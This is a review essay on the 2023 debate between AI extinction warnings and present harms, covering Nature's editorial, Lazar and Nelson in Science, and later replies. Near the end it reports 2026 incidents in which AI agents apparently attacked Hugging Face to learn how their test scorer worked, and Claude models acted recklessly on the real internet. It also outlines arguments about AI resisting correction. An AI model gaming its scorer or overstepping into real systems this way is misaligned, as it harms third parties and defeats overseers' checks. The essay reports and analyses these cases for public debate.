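# Nature and Science on AI Doomsday Talk and Present Harms: The 2023 Commentaries and the Replies

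## The extinction warnings of 2023 and Nature's editorial

In late June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That spring several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies, had publicly warned that AI might drive humanity extinct. *Nature*'s editors thought this talk did damage, and they wanted people to attend to the harm that AI systems were already causing. In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in the journal *Science* that keeping AI safe is a social task as well as a technical one. This account of both pieces relies on catalogue records and on other writers' quotations and summaries.

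### Two kinds of danger, two fields

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Philosophers include permanent dystopia and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that the debate over AI is mostly about extinction. They describe two routes to it. In the first, people cause the harm, by accident or on purpose, for instance when an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon. In the second, which is the more prominent worry, the system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. The argument for the second is roughly that designers find it hard to state exactly what they want, and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, since it achieves nothing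 once switched off. A system that could improve itself might overtake its makers, and by the time they noticed that its goals were wrong, it might be able to resist correction. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already cause. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, give the example of a recruitment program that favours men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men. They also mention Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, which had to ban answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human and were wrong more often than not. Lists of present harms usually include loss of privacy and work too.

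Each kind of danger has its own field. AI safety tries to prevent harm from AI, and many people identify it with technical work on advanced systems, though its proper scope is disputed. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and social harm, mostly in systems already in use. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself nearer the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also see a difference in diagnosis. They write that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that perpetuate old inequalities. Safety researchers would then ask what the recruitment program's designers told it to optimise, and ethics researchers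 would ask whose interests that served.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. The groups also seldom argue in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 papers from both fields on how far they engaged with the other field. About 95% fell under "disengagement", and only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation". Much of the hostility appears instead in press statements, speeches and opinion pages like those of spring 2023.

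### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, was the first of the spring's big warnings. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed, and the count later passed 31,000.

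Only part of the letter was about doomsday, though that is what people remember. The signatories asked whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace it, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs. They proposed auditing, watermarks for synthetic media, new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI, among other remedies. A campaigner against present harms could support most of these.

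Some of those campaigners still refused. The first work cited in the letter was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the people who wrote it, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered discussion towards imagined machines. The summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, says that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems.

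On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he feared both kinds of danger. He worried that fake images and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, and that workers would lose their jobs. He also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

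The attention Hinton received also drew objections. A week later, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, again including Gebru, wrote to protest that technology executives and their publicists had long defined the coverage of technology's risks. *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (Free Press, 2023) quotes their complaint that such "narrow perceptions of risk" were setting the terms of the debate, while the harms fell disproportionately on communities like their own. The week before they wrote, the White House had met the chief executives of Google and Microsoft and the makers of ChatGPT.

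The shortest and most famous of the warnings appeared on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its single sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The pause letter had raised a mixture of worries, whereas extinction was the only AI risk this statement named. The press release, which few people quote, added that society must also address the harms people already feel, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate ones.

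### What the editors argued

*Nature*'s editorial (volume 618, pages 885–886) states the journal's opinion and is not a research finding. It carries no author's name, so Häggström lists it under "Anonymous". Its weight comes from the journal. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023), a critic of the editorial, says he chose it as a target partly because *Nature* has a bigger platform in science policy than any individual scientist.

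Swoboda and colleagues give the fullest summary of the editorial and find two main charges in it. One is that talk of doomsday feeds a competition between nations to develop AI, from which technology firms profit. Price quotes the editors' claim that the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The reasoning seems to be that countries will not think it safe to leave a technology strong enough to end the world to their rivals. The editors added that such a race makes catastrophic conflict more likely, because it speeds up the next generation of AI-powered weapons. Although they argued against dwelling on future catastrophes, they were evidently willing to discuss a large future danger when its cause was a government or an army.

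The text of the pause letter fits this charge badly, since the signatories asked for an end to a "dangerous race" and for more regulation. But the editors' claim was about effects, and a call for restraint can have effects that the signatories do not want.

The editors also argue that the extinction story lets a narrow group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and regulation, shutting out other perspectives. The sixteen experts had made a similar argument in May. The list of signatories to the extinction statement only partly supports this charge. Executives were prominent, but so were academics with no company to protect, including philosophers, legal scholars and climate scientists.

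Both charges reflect the editors' comparison of doomsday talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issue. Price reads this as an attack on motives, and magicians do misdirect audiences on purpose, but the words he quotes could also describe an effect that nobody planned. The editorial concludes that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not constructive, but that "serious discussion about actual risks" and action to contain them are.

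Most of what *Nature* argued already had well-known defenders. Mittelstadt and Wachter had written on 15 May that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers". On the day of the extinction statement, Bender compared its backers to people who scream about a monster so that nobody looks at their data theft and energy use. In early June Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave a speech in Berlin. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, took her to be saying that talk of theoretical threats was drawing the world's attention away from bias, disinformation and surveillance. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained that month that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on at once. Price notes that the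 editors had spoken to some of the academics who held such views.

### Three claims in one

The editors claimed that talk of extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms (the distraction claim), that it serves the AI industry, and that the risk does not merit serious discussion. They treated these claims together, but each needs different evidence, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

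Talk of extinction can distract from present harms whether or not the extinction risk is real and whether or not any company gains from the talk. If newspapers and legislatures have limited time for AI, an hour spent on extinction is an hour not spent on problems such as biased hiring software. But if alarm about one danger makes people curious about the others, the distraction claim fails, even if the first danger is imaginary. Only observation can settle which of these happens, and a few researchers have since tried to measure it.

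Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the claim about industry in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement, without dismissing the risk. They wrote that the executives who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth, and that the regulations these executives wanted would entrench them further. *Nature*'s editors feared that doomsday talk would weaken the case for regulation, while Lazar, who also wrote in *Science* that July, and his co-authors feared that it would produce regulation that suits the largest firms. A company might profit either way, but the two fears need separate evidence.

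Evidence that extinction talk is profitable does not show that it distracts from present harms, either. Swoboda and colleagues set out the popular argument in steps. The first premise is that extinction talk has effects such as more investment in AI and more influence for executives. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harms. The second premise can be false even when the first is true, because the extra investment could also pay for work on current problems.

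The claim that the risk does not deserve serious discussion is separate from the claim that discussing it distracts from present harms. Whittaker, who made the distraction claim, also told her Berlin audience that there was "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence". In an essay that Meyer discusses in the same article, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the extinction camp's position as "non-scientific" and warned that the rules it wanted could create a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. But he did not want to shift attention to present harms, because he thought worries about bias and hate speech were misguided too, and he wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Swoboda and colleagues point out that even baseless fear could hurt the industry, because a company that stirred up alarm about the future would risk more regulation from worried politicians.

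Calling extinction risk a "distraction" assumes that it matters less than present harms. Häggström argues that if existential risk from AI is a "ghost story", as Whittaker called it, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if it is real, trying to silence the discussion is a mistake. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan believed that other risks were more urgent and that the industry stood to gain, and they concluded that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it". *Nature*'s "stop talking" requires the further judgement that the risk is not worth serious discussion, which is the judgement Price attacked.

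## Replies to the Nature editorial

The fullest early reply came from Huw Price and Matthew Connelly. Connelly, a historian, directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Price had been its academic director. In late July 2023 they argued in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that the editors had made a serious error of judgement, and they urged the journal to reconsider. In October *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023). The same month Price revised the essay under his own name as "Big Bang, Low Bar", and a peer-reviewed version followed in May 2024.

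Price and Connelly complained that the editors seemed to assume people cannot worry about two dangers at once. They thought this absurd, especially as the dangers are connected. If addictive apps damage people's mental health, for example, society becomes worse at dealing with every other threat. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had argued along these lines in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), and Price quotes their point that decisions about a technology now may heavily constrain later ones. But the main complaint was about how *Nature* had handled a risk.

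### Big bang, low bar

Price's rule is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks most people accept this when they hear it but forget it in public debate. He suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar" to guard against this mistake, as "correlation is not causation" guards against another.

The rule affects who bears the burden of proof, which Price illustrates with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room tests many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because the staff fear a false negative, which means dismissing a real danger. A criminal court instead lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones, so it puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. With AI, a false negative might kill everybody, so Price puts the burden on whoever wants to dismiss the risk.

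Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors could have met the burden of proof, because many leading AI scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had voiced the concern and the editors had no comparable body of experts to cite against them. He says that he is not taking a side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and he grants that there are major figures in both camps, but he thinks a split among experts is enough reason to take the danger seriously. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the hidden assumptions behind AI existential risk in 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe the idea that AI could outgrow human control as highly contested. By Price's standard, showing that the idea is contested is not enough to dismiss the danger.

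The editors could answer that they asked people to stop public doomsday talk and never estimated the probability of extinction. Someone could think that extinction deserves a research programme and also that open letters about it do harm. But this defence is hard to sustain because the editorial ends by calling for discussion of "actual risks" instead, which implies that extinction is not one of them.

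### The Challenger comparison

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, concluded that launching in freezing weather would be too dangerous. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

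Price concludes that decision-makers facing unfamiliar risks should listen to experts, expect to dislike what they hear, and ignore attacks on the experts' motives unless those motives affect the advice's credibility. He thinks *Nature*'s editors broke the last of these rules with their magician comparison. But motives are harder to set aside with AI, because some of the people who warn about it, though far from all, run the companies that build it. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, were urging their own employer to disappoint a customer.

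Price admits that the two cases differ. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part that failed, while the AI researchers were mostly worried about machines that match or exceed human abilities across many tasks, which nobody had built when he wrote. NASA also had a procedure for weighing warnings, though it failed. AI had no equivalent in 2023, and Price concludes that the responsibility fell on anyone able to influence the discussion, including the world's leading scientific journal.

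The point about design matters more than he allows. Boisjoly could point to a specific seal and a forecast temperature. The *Challenger* disaster is good evidence about how organisations should treat people who bring bad news, but it doesn't help much in judging how likely this warning is to be true.

### What the numbers can settle

NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly wanted a much safer comparison for a technology that might kill everyone, so they chose commercial aviation. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, or 36.5 million a year. If three a year end in serious accidents, the risk is 1 in 12 million per flight, which they round to 1 in 10 million.

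They call this figure of one in 10 million per flight a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from AI. It is an upper bound because a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, and by their own rule a danger to eight billion people requires a stricter limit. It is crude partly because it is a risk per flight, and there are so many flights that some still crash every year. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so one in 10 million could be the limit for each new model, for each year or for the whole history of the technology, and these are very different standards.

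The underlying rule, often written as p × L > C, is that a precaution is worth taking when the expected loss from a disaster is greater than what is given up to prevent it. Here p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens and C is what is given up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution uses up resources that could have saved 80 lives elsewhere. If the disaster would kill 800 people, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10. If it would kill all eight billion people, the chance need only be above 1 in 100 million.

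This is a strong argument against confident dismissal. Suppose a sceptic is 99 per cent sure that the arguments for AI extinction are worthless, and thinks that even if they are sound, the chance of extinction is only 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is still 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the aviation figure. Price asks whether people who dismiss the danger have honestly estimated the chance that they are wrong. Few of them have published an estimate.

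The same arithmetic would also justify expensive precautions against many far-fetched disasters. When L is the whole of humanity, almost any p is high enough, and including future generations lowers the threshold further. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets his money by making an enormous but wildly improbable threat. Price takes up the objection in the 2024 version, where he imagines NASA's exasperated official asking whether he may ever launch. Price answers that any practical response must rely on the experts who raise a concern, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

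That answer makes much of the argument depend on the experts' estimates, which are rough. A one-in-20 chance of catastrophe deserves to be taken seriously without a specially low bar, but if the chance is one in a trillion, the mugging objection returns. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with contested judgements, and that nobody had run large trials on *Challenger*'s seals either. That is true, but NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand, so it matters very much whose judgement one trusts.

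Even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction, that would not settle how much attention it should get relative to, say, biased hiring software. The formula counts a precaution as removing the whole danger, but most precautions reduce it only slightly. Funders and legislatures need to know how much good the next grant or hearing would do, and it may do more good if it goes to a smaller harm with a known remedy. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, which discusses Pascal's mugging in connection with risky physics, says that before letting such products of probability and impact sway a decision, one should have a minimum for the probability, a maximum for the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses that score as high or higher. Price says that his principle has implications for how people divide time and money, but he does not make these comparisons. He shows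 that extinction risk from AI deserves study, but not what share of attention it deserves, which was part of the editors' complaint.

An anonymous commenter made a similar point on a web forum for people worried about advanced AI. Several others on the forum were furious with the editorial. They called the headline needlessly divisive, complained that *Nature* was relying on its prestige instead of arguments, and feared that AI risk would become a partisan issue in the US Congress. The commenter thought the editors had one valid point, perhaps an unspoken one, that public engagement can improve the handling of today's less intelligent systems but not alignment research. Somebody replied that *Nature* was also telling researchers and policymakers what to focus on. That is a fair answer, since researchers can work on alignment even if the public cannot.

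### Does extinction talk have the effects that critics allege?

Price and Connelly mostly defended the seriousness of the risk. Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction claim in a paper they released in January 2025 and published in a journal that November. They reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews in the popular media, including *Nature*'s editorial, but did not claim that any one critic holds every step of it. The argument's first premise lists four alleged effects. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

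| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion | They find no evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could also pay for work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Executives are prominent, but many others take part | Probably not. Executives already had power and money | It could, but companies resist regulation in many industries |
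| AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is limited evidence | Doubtful. Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle, if the rules applied only to future systems |

The replies are most convincing on investment. ChatGPT came out months before the open letters and could have caused both the investment and the fear. But talk of all-powerful machines might have added to a boom that ChatGPT began, and "no evidence" here means that nobody has separated the two effects.

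Their treatment of executives is weaker. They point out that the heads of tobacco and energy companies also had great influence over policy, and usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison explains why policymakers listen to technology executives, but not why some of those executives warn that their own product might kill everyone, which is the odd behaviour that first made critics suspicious.

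Swoboda and colleagues give two examples that count against the picture of companies that talk publicly only about the distant future. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate output of the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, and a company with such contracts seems to want less discussion of every kind of harm. But apologizing for an embarrassing product is very different from lobbying, and neither example shows what companies tell legislators in private.

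Their political examples come from California and Washington. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, convincing fake images or recordings of people, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs, among other issues. Politicians can clearly attend to present harms while the extinction debate goes on. It is harder to tell whether they would have done more without that debate, and the vetoed bill did take up legislators' time.

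Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They accept that extinction talk could cause some distraction, even if not a significant amount, because certain remedies help with only one kind of risk. Someone worried about current systems might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. On a fixed budget, funding one person's priority leaves less money for the other's.

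Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, has an interest in the outcome because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though readers can check the paper's premises for themselves. A bigger limitation is that the paper contains no new measurements. Its claim that attention to present harms has held up relies on data from the blogger Erich Grunewald. The survey experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) came later.

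### Common causes

Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* on 10 August, that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes. If so, the quarrel over attention would matter much less. Both had helped draft the one-sentence extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They were answering the general charge that the statement distracted people from present harms, and did not mention *Nature*.

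Brauner and Chan's best example is an algorithm that a health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured a patient's need by past spending. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody had set out to build a racist system. They see this as a case of designers not knowing how to make a system reliably do what they intend, the same problem that worries them about far more powerful AI.

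The other cause Brauner and Chan name is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, driving them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to put increasingly capable systems in charge of companies and armies before anyone can make those systems safe. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. They suggest that an auditor who looks for bias in facial recognition could also look for signs that a system is escaping human control.

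The health-care case supports only part of this. It shows how a badly chosen objective does harm, which is the first step in the argument that AI could cause extinction. The later steps concern a system that gathers resources and resists correction. The hospital algorithm did neither, and once people noticed the fault, they could choose a better measure of need. Brauner and Chan themselves say that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

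Critics of doomsday talk can also use the idea of common causes to support their own position. If carelessness and greed cause both present harms and the risk of extinction, then fixing them for the sake of today's victims should reduce that risk too, without anyone having to spend much on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument and agree that curbing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks. They doubt that it would be enough, because people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

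In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. In September Anthropic described four incidents involving its own Claude models, and judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had misread or disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. The victims were real, so these were present harms, though they came from tests rather than ordinary use. They were also failures of alignment, which is where the extinction argument starts. In the Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist who had put off writing about existential risk because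 mass unemployment seemed more pressing took up the subject because of the incidents. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, complained that the AI companies' shaky finances should have been the story of the summer, so even these events revived the dispute about distraction. The incidents are weak evidence about extinction itself. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they were given, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to beat a test. To threaten humanity's survival, a system would also need the means to kill people on a vast scale and to withstand efforts to stop it, and neither investigation found a system with those means.

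## Lazar and Nelson in Science: AI safety as a social and technical problem

On 14 July 2023 *Science* published a one-page article by Seth Lazar, a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) described a sudden rush towards AI safety. Large AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on it while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with harm from existing products. Governments were following, and Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson objected that the field's technical agenda was "inadequate to address critical questions". They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could "truly limit current and potential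 dangers of advanced AI".

A sociotechnical approach treats an AI system's safety as a property of the technology together with the people, organisations and institutions around it. The safety of a recruitment program, for instance, depends on its code, on whether anyone reviews the applications it rejects, and on whether the employer faces consequences for discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller trace the technical agenda to a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed five problems. A system may cause damage as a side effect of its task, or get its reward without doing the task as intended. People may be unable to check all of its work. It may take dangerous actions while learning, or fail when conditions differ from those it trained on. A company could solve all five without settling who decides what the system is for, or who is responsible for the damage it does. According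 to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Lazar and Nelson's critical questions were about the accountability of AI companies and the governance of a technology that might transform society.

*Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, whereas Lazar and Nelson kept future danger on the agenda and wanted AI safety to include more people and more problems. That was unusual for critics of the field. Häggström expected to find safety and ethics researchers equally accusing each other of taking too much attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Lazar and Nelson come closest to such a complaint in their point about cuts to trust and safety teams. The cuts are only suggestive evidence that research on advanced AI took those teams' budget, since companies may have made them simply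 to save money.

In 2024, *Science* published another article on the subject, Jack Stilgoe's "Technological risks are not the end of the world", which was closer to *Nature*'s position. Häggström quotes Stilgoe's complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", leaving more mundane concerns neglected. Lazar and Nelson's proposal would partly address this complaint, because if bias counts as a safety problem, AI safety funding can pay for work on bias. But a funder could adopt the wider definition and keep funding the same projects as before.

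### Who controls the technology

Lazar had set out some of the reasoning at greater length in the May essay with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They argued that a reckless or malicious person with an AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They also said that if the executives who had signed the extinction statement really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They suspected that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a further scientific advance, which nobody could predict. In that case, they thought, harms that people could already reduce should come first. They also asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building godlike systems at all, a question that alignment research does not settle.

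A technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study existential risk soon published a rebuttal, arguing that societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction, and that a very hard problem may be urgent even if it is decades away. The technologist added that many of the signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, had nothing to gain, and that a company that met the challenge to shut down would let a less careful rival take the lead. In the technologist's view, only governments acting together could solve that problem, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

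The point about rivals answers the challenge well, but accepting it means granting much of Lazar's argument, since a purely technical agenda leaves out institutions like an international agency. The claim that people can always recover from concentrated power is doubtful, because a dictatorship with advanced AI might last indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The essay's argument about urgency has held up less well than its argument about control, which doesn't depend on dates. Häggström wrote in 2024 that as late as 2021 people still expected the critical breakthrough to be decades away, but that forecasts were now often under ten years. A shorter wait weakens the case for dealing with everything else first. The argument about control is still incomplete, because keeping AI away from malicious people would not help if a well-meaning owner's system misbehaved.

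### One harm at three levels

In October 2023, thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind gave the most detailed early account of what a sociotechnical approach would involve in practice. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) cited Lazar and Nelson among the scholars who had identified a gap in how people judge AI systems. Developers mostly tested the model, its data and its outputs. Weidinger and her colleagues proposed two further layers of testing, one for people's interaction with a system and one for its effects on society. They borrowed the idea from safety engineers, who had learned that checking each part of a complex system separately does not show that the whole is safe.

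One of Lazar and Nelson's examples is misinformation. In May 2023, an AI-generated image spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell.

At the capability layer, evaluators test whether a model is likely to produce falsehoods and how convincing they are. For text, they can ask the model questions that invite common misconceptions, or have people check its statements against Wikipedia. But falsehood is a poor measure of harm, because some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, deceives hardly anyone.

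The human interaction layer covers whether people believe what they see. Researchers can show volunteers real and synthetic material and measure who is fooled or whose opinions shift. The results depend on the audience's earlier beliefs and trust in the source. Remedies need testing too, because labeling some content "fake" can make people more likely to believe unlabeled content.

At the systemic layer, evaluators look for effects on whole institutions, such as a fall in public trust in the media or the spread of synthetic falsehoods through public sources. In the Pentagon case, a test of the image generator could have shown that it made realistic explosions, but not that newsrooms would share the picture without checking it.

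Weidinger and colleagues also collected the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and three quarters tested text. Only four covered audio and none covered video. Even in a popular area such as stereotyping and toxic content, where they counted 83 evaluations, 17 per cent addressed one question, whether a model links certain jobs to men or women.

They thought a model's developer should be mainly responsible for testing its capabilities, that companies building products on it were best placed to study users, and that governments and other outsiders were often best placed to study society. This division makes sense, since outsiders have the expertise and take a longer view. It also benefits a developer like Google by leaving much of the slowest and most expensive work to others.

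Their framework has a more serious limitation when the danger is extinction. They hoped it could coordinate the ethics and safety communities, and it does fit some catastrophic risks. If a model can describe how to make a dangerous pathogen, evaluators can also study whether a novice could follow the instructions and whether suppliers would refuse to sell the materials. But Weidinger and her colleagues say that harm to society can be measured only after people start using a system. Before then, evaluators must rely on forecasts and comparisons with older technologies. Society can learn from the early harms of misinformation, but it would have no chance to do so if a system permanently escaped human control.

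### Whose values, and who chooses them

In November 2023 Lazar's laboratory and two Stanford centres held a two-day workshop for AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and ethics. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that the organisers wanted to learn how AI safety could fulfil its promise to reduce both present and future harms. Participants spent much of the workshop discussing who gets a say.

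Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT answered it with an argument from AI safety itself. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, a program that optimises only some of the things a person cares about, perhaps because the others are hard to measure, eventually leaves that person arbitrarily badly off. This happens because the program keeps sacrificing what it ignores for further gains in what it measures. If each of those things matters to a different person, the same proof implies that a program which ignores somebody's interests will eventually harm that person, as well as failing to help. Listeners pointed out that the proof treats the things people care about as independent. Where interests overlap, the ignored person may still do well. Even so, the argument is a persuasive one to put to safety researchers, since many of them already accept the single-person version.

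Other speakers had tried to involve more people in writing rules for AI. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. A team from Google DeepMind had drawn up rules from focus groups of women and members of ethnic minorities. The audience worried that keeping only widely accepted rules would favour the majority, and asked whether a leading AI developer should be running democratic exercises. In both projects a company set the terms, so participants could influence the rules but could not insist that the company adopt them.

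The workshop concluded that the best chance of making AI safer is to "widen the coalition" working on it. This is modest, and Curtis, Iyer and colleagues went further in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They cited Lazar and Nelson and proposed research on liability law, support for whistleblowers, AI accidents in their social setting, and which forms of public deliberation lead to robust agreement. They warned against "democracy washing" and wanted deliberation to have real power over decisions. They left out ideas that involved no new research, such as founding public institutions or changing how companies are structured, though these may be what accountability most needs.

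### What counts as AI safety?

The word "safety" now appears in laws and in the names of government institutes, so its meaning has consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with California's vetoed bill on the largest models. A committee that advises the US government on AI also took the broad view, and Data & Society quotes its warning that a narrow view of AI safety "will produce an incomplete view of safe AI systems".

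Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that because AI safety aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, it already includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as work on catastrophe. Many safety researchers would accept this definition, they say, but talk and act as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. They care about the label because a field's boundaries affect who gets invited to advise governments and which projects win funding. Their definition does not determine how to divide the funding, though. They want people to judge each project on its merits, which still requires comparing, say, an audit of hiring software with a study of deception in advanced models.

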